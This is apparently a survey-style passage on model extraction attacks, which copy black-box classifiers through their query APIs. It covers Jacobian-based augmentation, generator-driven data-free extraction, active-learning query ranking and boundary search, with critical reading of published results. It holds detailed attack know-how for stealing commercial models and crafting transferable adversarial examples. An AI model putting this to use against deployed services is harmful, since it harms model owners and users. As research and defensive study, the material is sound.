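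The direction of the step matters a lot in the earlier example of a line from 0 to 1. The attacker has labelled points at 0.2 (A) and 0.8 (B), the surrogate's boundary is at 0.5, the target's is at 0.3, and each step is 0.15 long. The original formula produces queries at 0.05 and 0.95, whose labels the attacker could have predicted. Steps in the opposite direction produce queries at 0.35 and 0.65. The target labels both B, and the surrogate's boundary moves to 0.275, much closer to the target's. In the next round, however, steps from 0.2, 0.35 and 0.8 land on 0.35, 0.2 and 0.65, which the attacker has already queried. The only new query is at 0.5, between two points labelled B.

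### How the number of queries grows

Each round doubles the training set, so an attacker who starts with $n$ images has made $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. The table gives this count for the two surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on MetaMind's answers.

| Round | Queries from 100 hand-drawn digits | Accuracy | Queries from 150 MNIST images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
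| 0 | 100 | 18.70% | 150 | 24.86% |
| 1 | 200 | 19.89% | 300 | 41.37% |
| 2 | 400 | 29.79% | 600 | 65.38% |
| 3 | 800 | 36.87% | 1,200 | 74.86% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 40.64% | 2,400 | 80.36% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 56.95% | 4,800 | 79.18% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 67.00% | 9,600 | 81.20% |

The surrogate that started from MNIST images produced adversarial examples with a transfer rate of 84.24%. It had nearly all its final accuracy after four rounds. The last two rounds used three quarters of the queries and added less than one percentage point of accuracy.

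Papernot and colleagues slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The attacker runs the first $\sigma$ rounds as usual. In each later round, the attacker draws $\kappa$ images at random from the training set and makes new images only from those. The total becomes

$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma).$$

With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, and ten rounds take 3,600 instead of 102,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same procedure to train neural network and logistic regression surrogates. Every image has an equal chance of selection, so the method does not favor the images that would be most informative to query.

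### Step size and sign

Changing the step size $\lambda$ altered the surrogate's accuracy by no more than 3%, but larger steps made its adversarial examples transfer less well. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the transfer rate from 22.35% to 10.82% for pixel shifts of 0.25, and from 85.22% to 82.07% for shifts of 0.5. However, Juuti and colleagues found that larger steps improved transfer on both digits and traffic signs when they used a modified version of the method. The best step size evidently depends on the rest of the procedure.

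Papernot and colleagues got a bigger improvement by reversing the direction of the steps every $\tau$ rounds:

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor}.$$

After nine rounds against a neural network trained on digits, the surrogate's agreement with the target was 89.28% when the sign of some steps was reversed and 78.01% when all steps had the same sign. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.90%, still higher than with the original method, but reduced the number of queries from 51,200 to 3,200, according to the formulas. Reversing the sign did not help against a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps.

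Their explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond the permitted range, so the attacker has to clip them. The sign problem suggests another possible reason. If the positive steps lead away from the surrogate's boundary, the negative ones lead towards it, and only the alternating version queries both sides. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Attacks on traffic signs, Amazon and Google

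Papernot and colleagues trained the target themselves, a traffic-sign classifier, on 35,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. With pixel shifts of 0.3, adversarial examples from their three surrogates transferred at rates between 64.24% and 69.03%. The least accurate surrogate started from 500 photographs, and its examples transferred at least as well as the others'. A more accurate surrogate with the same architecture started from 1,000. By the doubling formula, these two surrogates took 32,000 and 64,000 queries, so the extra 32,000 improved accuracy but not transfer. Both totals are large for a target trained on 35,000 images.

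The remaining targets were digit classifiers that Amazon's and Google's services had trained on MNIST, each about 92% accurate. Amazon's service returned probabilities, but the researchers kept only the top class. The table gives the share of altered test images that each target misclassified, again with shifts of 0.3. The neural network and logistic regression surrogates each started from 100 images.

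| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with alternating signs and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, which has flat boundaries between classes. For a surrogate of the same kind, 800 queries were enough, and 5,600 more raised the rate by only a quarter of a point. These results were striking in 2016, but digit classifiers are easy to copy, and a shift of 0.3 is large. The researchers report trying only one other source of queries, Gaussian noise, so the experiments don't show how much of the success came from following the gradients.

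### Later tests of the Jacobian step

Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on digits for ten rounds, reaching 102,400 queries. The surrogate's agreement with the target on uniformly random images stopped rising after the sixth round, at 6,400 queries. They suspected that the steps had begun to produce near-duplicates. When they plotted six successive steps for a small network with two-dimensional inputs, the new points overlapped after the first step. To fix this, they aimed each step at a different class chosen at random and divided it into several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time.

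The new steps helped, but on digits, tuning the surrogate's learning rate and training time helped more. Tuning raised the transfer rate from 56.2% to 77.0%, and the new steps then raised it to 82.6%.

The researchers also tried random changes of brightness or colour, which use no gradients. On digits, with the same number of queries, the transfer rate was 27% instead of 77%. On traffic signs, random colour changes gave a much more faithful surrogate than the original step, scoring 0.64 against 0.40 on a measure of agreement that weights every class equally. But only 9.5% of the resulting adversarial examples made the target return the particular wrong class the attacker wanted, compared with 59.3% for the original step. Gradient steps can therefore help in preparing adversarial examples even where they produce a less faithful surrogate overall.

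Kariyappa and colleagues got much worse results with the Jacobian method on harder images. They started from 100 real examples and ran six rounds against a classifier of house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset. The surrogate reached 17.16% accuracy, compared with 77.68% for one trained on pure noise. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the Jacobian method reached 25.11% and noise reached 10.00%, the same as guessing. They attribute the poor results partly to the new images being too similar to the original 100.

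### Adversarial examples as queries

An attacker can get closer to the surrogate's boundary by replacing the fixed step with a full adversarial attack that stops soon after the surrogate's prediction changes. Yu, Yang and colleagues did this against commercial image classifiers in *CloudLeak* (2020). They built their surrogates by retraining only the last few layers of networks already trained on large public image collections. In each round, they turned a new set of relevant photographs into adversarial examples against the current surrogate and sent those to the target.

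They compared several ways of making the examples, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a different class and lets the attacker set how confident the surrogate must be in its wrong answer. A low confidence setting leaves the image just across the boundary. Their own method, FeatureFool, alters an image until the surrogate's internal representation of it is closer to that of a guide image from another class than to that of the original image, by a margin the attacker chooses.

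The table shows the surrogates' accuracy with random photographs and with FeatureFool, at the three query budgets tested for each service.

| Target, with its accuracy | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs (77.93%) | 10.2% → 16.0% (430) | 45.3% → 66.9% (1,290) | 70.0% → 76.1% (2,150) |
| Microsoft, flowers (90.69%) | 26.3% → 31.9% (510) | 64.0% → 72.4% (1,530) | 79.2% → 88.1% (2,550) |
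| Clarifai, offensive images (92.10%) | 65.1% → 76.2% (500) | 72.3% → 87.1% (1,000) | 76.1% → 91.6% (1,500) |
| Face++, facial emotions (72.10%) | 26.1% → 44.0% (680) | 43.1% → 65.3% (1,360) | 58.1% → 70.8% (2,000) |

FeatureFool beat random photographs every time. Its advantage grew from the smallest query budget to the middle one in all four cases. From the middle budget to the largest, it fell for traffic signs and emotions and rose slightly for flowers and offensive images. These results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of adversarial queries shrinks as the number of queries grows.

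The results also suggest that closeness to the surrogate's boundary matters. FeatureFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both control how far an image goes past the boundary, produced more accurate surrogates than two adversarial attacks without that control, at every budget and on every service. However, accuracy was measured on ordinary images, so the results don't show whether the surrogates' adversarial examples transferred better.

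### When the surrogate's boundary is in the wrong place

Yu and colleagues say their queries lie approximately on the target's boundary. They justify the method with a linear example, in which enough points on a flat boundary determine it exactly. But the attacker computes the queries on the surrogate, and points on the surrogate's boundary don't determine the target's.

An answer that corrects a deep network's boundary in one place may leave it misplaced elsewhere, which is hardly a problem when the boundary is a line. The problem is worst at the start. In the attack that began with hand-drawn digits, the first 100 images made from the surrogate's gradients raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points. At Yu and colleagues' smallest budget for traffic signs, about ten queries for each of the 43 classes, no method of making queries got above 16%.

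Papernot and colleagues observed the same problem in the gradients. They compared the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients pixel by pixel on MNIST images, at the start of training and after three and six rounds. The signs matched more often than chance near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and the match improved with training. An attacker's first steps therefore follow the directions that match the target's least.

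Even a well-explored surrogate boundary can be useless if it lies among unrealistic inputs. Juuti and colleagues tested an older method by Tramèr and colleagues, which uses random images for a quarter of its queries and points close to the surrogate's boundary for the rest. It finds these points by searching along lines between existing images. After 102,400 queries, the surrogate agreed with the target on uniformly random images better than any other surrogate they tested, but its agreement score on real digits was 6.3%.

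### Generators trained to find disagreement

One way to correct for a misplaced surrogate boundary is to use the target's answers when constructing queries as well as when labelling them. Kariyappa and colleagues did this in MAZE, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, did it in a similar attack known as DFME. Both attacks start without any real images. They train a second network, the generator, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The attacker sends the image to the target $V$ and the surrogate $S$ and measures how much their outputs differ. Training adjusts the surrogate to reduce the difference and the generator to increase it:

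$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))\big].$$

On the line, the two models predict different classes only between 0.3 and 0.5, so a generator that maximised disagreement about the class would produce queries there. But the loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares scores or probabilities, which can differ widely even where both models predict the same class, so the generator doesn't necessarily produce images near either boundary.

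To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how changes to an image affect the target's output, and the target's gradients are hidden. Both attacks estimate the effect by changing the image very slightly in a random direction $u$ and querying the target again. For an image with $d$ numbers, the estimate from one direction is

$$d \cdot \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\, u,$$

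with $\epsilon = 0.001$. Averaging over $m$ directions improves the estimate but takes $m+1$ queries per image. MAZE uses ten directions and batches of 128 images, so one cycle of training takes 2,048 queries, of which 1,408 go to the generator and only 640 to the surrogate. DFME uses a single direction, which leaves 71% of the queries for the surrogate.

The estimate also requires soft labels, because such a small change almost never alters a hard label, and the attacker then learns nothing about which way to adjust the generator. *CaBaGe* (2024) notes that DFME performs poorly against targets that return only hard labels.

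With soft labels, DFME trained a surrogate for SVHN to 95.2% accuracy with 2 million queries, against the target's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, its surrogate reached 88.1% with 20 million queries, against the target's 95.5%. MAZE reported 89.85% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, against a target with 92.26%. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE, whose authors declined to share their code, and got no higher than 45.6%. DFME's SVHN result is less impressive than it looks, because Truong and colleagues also trained a surrogate to over 84% on SVHN using completely random images.

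An inaccurate early surrogate also hinders these attacks. Truong and colleagues suggest that it gives the generator little guidance at first, so precise gradient estimates would waste queries. In their tests, the surrogate reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries when they estimated gradients with one random direction, and after 20 million with ten. They also propose training a rough surrogate on any available images before starting the generator. Kariyappa and colleagues found that giving MAZE even 100 of the target's training images reduced the queries it needed by a factor of 2 to 24.

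### Generators since 2021

Oliynyk and colleagues calculate that attacks without real data take more than 100 queries, on average, for every example in the target's training set, and they don't currently consider such attacks a practical threat to complex tasks. Several later methods try to use fewer queries. According to *DeepTracer* (2025), recent attacks do this by training two surrogates. One of these attacks, DisGUIDE, trains the generator to make the surrogates disagree. The attacker can compute both surrogates' gradients directly, so training the generator no longer requires gradient estimates from the target. But the generator again depends on surrogates alone, and two surrogates trained on the same answers can make the same mistake. According to *CaBaGe*, another method, IDEAL, queries the generated images on which the surrogate is most confident, contrary to the usual advice to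 query near the decision boundary.

Generators are still in use in 2026. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats them as central to copying a model without data, and describes newer versions that select and reuse images or aim for uncertain images near boundaries. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for intrusion detection systems in energy networks, uses MAZE and DisGUIDE as the attacks to detect. *Dagger* (2026) reports that generators for attacking graph models are still unstable to train and need a "massive query budget".

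*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) replaces the specially trained generator with a diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned to produce realistic pictures. The attack used 5,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10. In the same comparison, DFME and DisGUIDE did little better than random guessing, and their generators produced similar-looking noise. DFME was designed for soft labels and 4,000 times as many queries, so its failure here is unsurprising. But the result does show that a few thousand queries are too few to train a generator from scratch on the target's answers.

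## Ranking candidate queries by uncertainty and diversity

Attackers can usually make or download far more images than they can query. Running images through the surrogate uses no queries, so attackers can score every candidate and send only the highest-ranked ones to the target. The usual scoring method is uncertainty sampling, which comes from active learning. The attacker queries the candidates for which the current surrogate's predictions are least certain.

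### Measures of uncertainty

A surrogate gives each input a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$. The highest is $p_{(1)}$ and the second highest is $p_{(2)}$. The table applies three common scores to two candidates in a three-class problem. The surrogate's probabilities are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) for candidate A and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for candidate B.

| Score | Formula | Candidate A | Candidate B | Choice |
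|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence (highest wins) | $1 - p_{(1)}$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin (lowest wins) | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy, in bits (highest wins) | $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$ | 1.07 | 1.57 | B |

"Margin" here means the gap between two probabilities, which is zero exactly on the surrogate's decision boundary. Candidate A is almost on it.

Least confidence and entropy instead favour inputs for which several classes are still plausible, which tend to lie near places where three or more classes meet. Both scores rank candidate B above an input with probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0), even though that input lies on the boundary. Inputs like B can still be worth querying, because if the surrogate's probabilities were correct, the target's hard label would supply 1.57 bits of information for candidate B and only 1.07 for candidate A. With two classes, all three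 scores produce the same ranking.

Query by committee uses several surrogates instead of one. The attacker trains $m$ of them on the same answers, for example from different starting weights, and counts the number $V_c$ that predict each class. A common score is the entropy of the votes:

$$-\sum_c \frac{V_c}{m} \log_2 \frac{V_c}{m}.$$

If five surrogates split three to two on candidate A, it scores 0.97 bits. If all five give candidate B the probabilities above, they all vote for the first class and B scores zero, although each surrogate is unsure. After a split vote, either answer from the target contradicts some of the five models, which stand in for the version space.

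A committee needs no extra queries, but it multiplies the training time. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, describe a faster method that switches off random parts of a single network to obtain many slightly different ones. Wang and Luan's survey, *Army of Thieves*, includes a committee-based attack that ranks candidates by the entropy of the committee's combined prediction and by disagreement over labels.

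### Why probabilities are a poor guide to distance

A network computes a score $z_c$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The ratio of the top two probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their scores. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is roughly that gap divided by the gap's slope with respect to the input.

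In a two-class surrogate, an input with a score gap of 1 and a slope of 0.5 is about 2 units from the decision boundary, while an input with a gap of 2 and a slope of 4 is about 0.5 units away. The surrogate gives the first input a top probability of 0.73 and the second 0.88, so every uncertainty score ranks the first input higher, even though it is four times as far from the boundary.

The probabilities can also change when the boundary doesn't. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves the boundary in place, but it changes candidate A's probabilities to (0.55, 0.45, 0.00) and candidate B's to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), so A now ranks first on all three uncertainty scores. Longer training often makes a network more confident in a similar way, so an attacker who ranks by entropy could select a different batch even if the boundary hasn't moved.

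Ducoffe and Precioso point to adversarial examples as evidence of the same problem. A tiny change can move an image across the boundary even when the network is very confident about the original, so high confidence doesn't show that the boundary is far away.

### Adversarial perturbations as a measure of distance

They turned this observation into a selection rule, DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL). The learner runs an adversarial attack on every candidate and queries those that need the smallest change to switch class. DFAL uses an attack called DeepFool. For a two-class network with score $f$, each step treats the network as linear near the current image and moves to where the boundary would then be:

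$$x_{l+1} = x_l - \frac{f(x_l)}{\|\nabla f(x_l)\|^2}\, \nabla f(x_l).$$

The attack repeats this until the predicted class changes. For a linear model, one step reaches the boundary by the shortest route. For a deep network, the total change is at least as long as the shortest route, so DFAL can overestimate the distance to the boundary but not underestimate it.

Ducoffe and Precioso tested the rule as ordinary active learning, with correct labels and no target model. They trained two networks on each of three image collections (digits, shoes and bags, and doodles) and measured accuracy after 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 labels. DFAL did better than random selection in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Selection by entropy did worse than random selection in 15, including five of the six with only 100 labels. On digits, the smaller network reached 98.02% accuracy with 1,000 labels chosen by DFAL, 96.41%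 with entropy and 95.31% with random selection.

Some of DFAL's advantage may come from extra training data. For every image it queries, the original method also adds the altered copy to the training set under the same label. This is reasonable when a person labels the images, because the two look alike, but riskier when a target model does, because its boundary may run between them. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) discards the copies to make its comparison with other selection rules fair.

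Queries chosen with one surrogate are sometimes useful for training another. On digits, the images that DFAL chose with the smaller network brought the larger one to 97.80%, compared with 94.46% for random images. On doodles, images chosen with the larger network gave the smaller one no advantage.

### Avoiding redundant queries

All the scores so far rate each candidate separately, which works badly when the attacker chooses a batch of queries. Attackers usually choose batches with deep networks, because a single new example hardly affects training. Near-duplicates get nearly the same score, so the top of the ranking may consist of many versions of one image.

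The earlier line, with labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8, shows the drawback of ranking by uncertainty alone. A batch of the four candidates nearest the surrogate's boundary might be 0.485, 0.495, 0.505 and 0.515. The target puts all four in the upper class, so the attacker learns that the boundary is between 0.2 and 0.485, which the query at 0.485 would have established by itself. Four evenly spaced queries, at 0.32, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.68, narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.32. Retraining after every query would narrow it further, since four rounds of bisection leave a gap of 0.0375.

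To spread out a batch, an attacker can measure each candidate's distance to the nearest input already queried and prefer large distances. The greedy k-centre method does this one pick at a time:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in U} \; \min_{x' \in S} \| g(x) - g(x') \|,$$

where $U$ contains the remaining candidates and $S$ contains the inputs already queried or chosen. After each pick, the attacker moves $x^*$ into $S$ and repeats the calculation, so a near-duplicate of $x^*$ immediately drops to the bottom. Sener and Savarese's core-set method, which Ducoffe and Precioso used for comparison, is based on the same idea. If every image in the pool is close to some labelled image, a network that fits the labelled ones should do about as well on the rest.

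The function $g$ determines what counts as different. It can return an image's pixels, or the surrogate's internal features or predicted probabilities for that image. If $g$ returns probabilities, distance in the k-centre method also partly measures uncertainty. When the surrogate is confident about everything in $S$, the most distant candidate is the one whose probabilities are closest to equal. A known weakness of the method is that it tends to select outliers, which are far from everything else and may do little to improve the surrogate on ordinary inputs.

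An attacker can also spread queries along the boundary or across classes. *Robust Active Learning* describes MCP, a method that takes low-margin candidates evenly from different parts of the boundary. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) list three things that make a set of queries useful: resemblance to the target's training data, wide coverage of possible inputs, and balance between classes. Balance may matter less when the target returns soft labels. In one of their tests, the attacker had no images from one of ten classes of clothing, yet the surrogate still recognised 92.9% of that class because it had learned from the small probabilities the target gave that class on other images.

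### Ranking adversarial candidates

Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, combined uncertainty and diversity in an attack like the one on MetaMind. They first compared ways of generating candidates, without ranking them. Starting from 100 images, ten per class, they doubled the training set each round with one of six methods. Three follow the surrogate's gradient: the fast gradient sign method, an iterated version of it, and the fast gradient value method, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. JSMA alters only a limited number of influential pixels. The other two are DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

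The MNIST target was a convolutional network with 99.24% accuracy, and its surrogate had a single convolutional layer. For CIFAR-10, the target was a ResNet with over 91% accuracy and the surrogate was a VGG-19 network. The table shows the target's accuracy on adversarial examples made with the surrogate, so lower figures mean a stronger attack, and the last column shows agreement.

| Candidates | MNIST, 3,200 queries | MNIST, 6,400 | MNIST, 25,600 | CIFAR-10, 25,600 | Agreement, CIFAR-10, 25,600 |
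|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 14.39% | 12.89% | 6.52% | 34.13% | 84.12% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 14.26% | 13.17% | 6.56% | 38.13% | 78.37% |
| Gradient value | 12.09% | 13.74% | 7.52% | 32.64% | 79.51% |
| JSMA | 16.39% | 13.73% | 11.08% | 36.81% | 79.75% |
| DeepFool | 8.32% | 8.01% | 6.25% | 25.79% | 79.71% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 11.96% | 6.93% | 5.63% | 33.77% | 72.57% |

Li and colleagues concluded that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner make the best queries because their images cross the surrogate's boundary. The MNIST results support this, but on CIFAR-10 only DeepFool stands out. Carlini–Wagner did no better there than the gradient value method and produced the surrogate with the lowest agreement.

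In the second experiment, the researchers made candidates with the Carlini–Wagner attack but queried only ten per round. They chose these at random, by entropy, or by margin, and repeated each test with a diversity criterion. To combine the two criteria, they ranked the candidates once by uncertainty and once by pixel distance to the nearest image in the training set, then added the two positions. A candidate in 15th place on both lists, with a total of 30, ranks ahead of one that is 3rd for uncertainty but 40th for distance, with a total of 43. Adding positions avoids converting uncertainty and distance to a common scale.

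The next table shows how many queries the attack took to reduce the target's accuracy on adversarial examples to 10%. The attack without ranking doubled its queries in the first few rounds and then used reservoir sampling.

| Dataset | No ranking | Entropy | Entropy and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 10,000 | over 1,600 | 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | over 25,600 | over 5,000 | 400 |

Adding diversity also improved agreement. On MNIST, the surrogate reached 85% agreement after 200 queries when candidates were ranked by both entropy and diversity, and after more than 600 when they were ranked by entropy alone. The Carlini–Wagner candidates were all already near the surrogate's boundary and came from the same 100 images, so they may have differed little in uncertainty and often duplicated one another.

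These reductions look smaller when compared with the first experiment. Without any ranking, Carlini–Wagner candidates brought the MNIST target below 10% with between 3,200 and 6,400 queries, and DeepFool candidates did so with between 1,600 and 3,200. So 600 queries is 5 to 11 times fewer than the unranked Carlini–Wagner run needed, rather than at least 17 times fewer, going by the second table.

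The CIFAR-10 result is harder to believe. No unranked attack in the first experiment reduced the target's accuracy below 25.79%, so "over 25,600" means that the attack never reached 10%. With ranking, 100 starting images and 300 chosen queries supposedly reduced accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten equally common classes. The researchers don't explain how so few queries could do this when 25,600 similar ones could not.

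The attacks also differed in how often they retrained the surrogate. Adding ten queries per round takes 50 rounds to reach 600, while doubling the number of queries each round passes 600 in three. The attack that chose ten candidates at random is a fairer comparison. On MNIST it eventually did about as well as the attack without ranking, which suggests that the ranking made the difference, rather than the extra retraining. But Li and colleagues tested only one pair of models per dataset and reported averages of five or ten runs without their spread. They also don't state the size of the pixel shifts in these tests, which strongly affects transfer rates.

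### Choosing from a pool of unrelated photographs

Li and colleagues' attacker starts with images from the target's own dataset, whereas Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, assumed an attacker who has none. They used 100,000 unlabeled, shrunken ImageNet photographs to copy classifiers of digits, CIFAR-10 images and German traffic signs. The targets returned hard labels. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target so that differences in architecture would not affect the comparison of selection rules.

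The attacker used a fifth of each query budget to label validation images, which determined when to stop training, and a tenth to label a random starting set. The attacker then chose the remaining queries in ten equal batches and retrained the surrogate from scratch after each one. With a budget of 10,000, that means 2,000 validation queries, 1,000 starting queries and ten batches of 700.

The researchers compared five rules: random choice, entropy, k-centre on the surrogate's predicted probabilities, DFAL, and DFAL followed by k-centre, where DFAL makes a shortlist and k-centre picks a varied batch from it. They used DFAL only to rank candidates and never queried the altered images it produces. The table shows agreement on the target's own test images for the smallest and largest of five budgets.

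| Rule | Digits, 10,000 | Digits, 30,000 | CIFAR-10, 10,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | Signs, 10,000 | Signs, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.64% | 97.36% | 63.75% | 76.82% | 67.72% | 83.84% |
| Entropy | 94.64% | 97.38% | 63.36% | 76.75% | 67.30% | 85.49% |
| K-centre | 95.80% | 97.95% | 64.20% | 78.26% | 70.89% | 85.93% |
| DFAL | 95.75% | 97.80% | 62.49% | 77.00% | 72.71% | 83.98% |
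| DFAL and k-centre | 95.40% | 98.18% | 61.52% | 78.36% | 70.79% | 86.71% |

Pal and colleagues emphasise that the combined rule won 8 of the 15 comparisons, against 5 for k-centre and 2 for DFAL. The gains are less impressive. Averaged over all 15, k-centre and the combined rule each beat random choice by 1.8 percentage points, DFAL by 1.3 and entropy by 0.4. By comparison, 5,000 more random queries raised agreement on CIFAR-10 from 63.75% to 68.93%. Using soft labels instead of hard ones helped even more, raising the best CIFAR-10 result at 10,000 queries from 64.20% to 77.29%.

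Entropy did better on text. Pal and colleagues also copied three text classifiers, using Wikipedia sentences as the pool, and entropy beat random choice by an average of 1.9 points and k-centre by 2.1. Two of the classifiers were binary, so entropy, margin and least confidence would have chosen the same sentences for them.

An earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), reports a much more favourable result. On an additional target, a Fashion-MNIST classifier, the combined rule beat random choice by 9 to 14 points at every budget. The paper's main results from 2020 leave this dataset out. But agreement under the combined rule fell from 83.24% to 80.83% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000, so single results can be off by a couple of points, which is more than the average gain on the other three image datasets.

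For an attacker who wants adversarial examples, transfer rates matter more than agreement. With pixel shifts of 0.25, 59.55% of digit examples transferred when DFAL chose the queries, compared with 49.77% for random queries and 47.75% for k-centre. On CIFAR-10, random queries gave the highest rate, 85.76%. On traffic signs, all the rates were between 93.3% and 93.9%. The rules that most improved agreement did little or nothing to improve transfer, except for DFAL on digits.

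### Ranking methods since 2025

Researchers still use these rules. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) found with random queries that surrogates copy fine-tuned foundation models more closely than older ResNet classifiers, and saw the same pattern with the entropy and k-centre rules. Oliynyk and colleagues tested ActiveThief's approach on a pool of 45,000 images generated by a diffusion model, against three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned hard labels. The table gives the change in agreement compared with random choice.

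| Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target | Pretrained ResNet-34 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.77 | +1.92 | +1.08 |
| 5,000 | −0.16 | +3.14 | −2.15 |
| 10,000 | +3.28 | +5.15 | +4.98 |
| 20,000 | +1.23 | +2.60 | +4.46 |

Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with a small budget, the random starting set is too small for the surrogate to learn which candidates are worth querying. By 20,000 queries, the attacker has queried nearly half the pool, so the ranked and random selections overlap more. They also tried turning images into adversarial examples before ranking them, as Li and colleagues had done. At 10,000 queries, this gave lower agreement on all three targets than ranking the unaltered images.

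*CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) changes the ranking rule as the attack proceeds, because the early surrogate is weak. It attacks graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as researchers linked by co-authored papers. The attacker knows the links and queries one node at a time, up to 20 per class. CEGA ranks the nodes by how central they are in the network, by entropy, and by whether the attacker has already queried many similar nodes, then takes a weighted average of the three rankings. Centrality gets the most weight at first because it doesn't depend on the surrogate, and the other two gain weight as the surrogate improves.

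Across six datasets, CEGA's agreement was 2.0 to 4.6 points higher than with randomly chosen nodes. Removing entropy from the ranking lowered agreement on every dataset, by up to 13.4 points, and made it worse than random choice on three. Removing diversity changed average agreement by at most 0.4 points and raised it slightly on two datasets.

Diversity made a large difference to Li and colleagues' attack and almost none to CEGA. This may be because Li and colleagues' candidates were altered copies of a few images, while the nodes of a real network are already varied. The experiments can't confirm this, because they also differ in their models, data and measures. Because of such differences, *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, declines to rank copying methods from different papers. It recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries and comparing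 how many queries each method needs to reach the same agreement.

Some newer attacks leave uncertainty out of the first stage. *Cutpurse* (2026) copies classifiers of tabular data, such as spreadsheet records. It makes candidates by mixing the values of two records or changing some values in one, and discards any that are unusually far from all the original records, which guards against the outliers that k-centre tends to pick. It then repeatedly queries the candidate farthest from its current pool. The candidate joins the pool only if the target gives some class a probability above 0.8, whereas uncertainty sampling favours ambiguous examples. Cutpurse can collect such clear-cut examples because its second stage searches for the boundary separately.

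## Searching for the target's own boundary

A poor surrogate ranks candidate queries badly. An attacker can instead choose each input based on the target's response to the previous one. This search approaches the target's boundary even if the surrogate is inaccurate, but each step requires a query to the target.

### The price of one boundary point

With hard labels, the basic method is bisection, which takes ten queries to locate the boundary to within 0.001 on a segment of length 1. Bisection also works with more than two classes, because if the target assigns the midpoint to a third class, both halves contain a boundary and the attacker can search either half.

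At ten bisection queries per boundary point, 1,000 queries locate 100 points. The attacker could instead use them to label 1,000 separately chosen inputs. Each bisection query can yield a full bit of information, but all ten bits concern one place on the boundary. The last five of the ten queries lie within 1/64 of the segment's length from the crossing, so they are nearly duplicates as training examples. Separate inputs can test the boundary in ten times as many places, although each label shows only which side of the boundary one input is on.

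Whether to locate fewer crossings precisely or more crossings roughly depends on the shape of the boundary. Determining a flat boundary in 784 dimensions takes 784 points. At ten bisection queries per point, that is 7,840 queries, which is close to the minimum. If the boundary is curved, a surrogate that misplaces it by 0.1 elsewhere gains little from knowing one crossing to within 0.001, so the attacker can stop each bisection early. Four queries locate a crossing to within 1/16 and seven to within 1/128, so 1,000 queries can locate 250 or 142 crossings at those precisions.

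Soft labels shorten the search. In a two-class logistic regression, the log of the ratio of the two probabilities changes at a constant rate along any line segment. The attacker can therefore calculate exactly where the ratio reaches 1 from the answers at the two ends, without halving the segment. For a deep network, the same calculation gives only an estimate, but a good estimate can replace several halvings.

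### Line search and adaptive retraining

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, compared three ways of using a limited number of hard-label queries. The first queries points drawn uniformly at random. The second, line-search retraining, bisects line segments to find points near the target's boundary, then trains a surrogate on every point queried during the search. The third, adaptive retraining, follows the usual active-learning loop, querying batches of points along the surrogate's boundary. They also tested Lowd and Meek's older attack, which uses line searches to calculate a linear model's weights directly.

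On linear two-class models, both boundary methods beat random points, and adaptive retraining was the most efficient of the three. With 827 queries on average, its surrogates agreed with the target on over 99% of tested inputs. Lowd and Meek's attack did worse than adaptive retraining on small budgets and needed about 2,050 queries on average to work well. It was clearly the best method once the budget allowed a line search in every dimension, as expected for a flat boundary.

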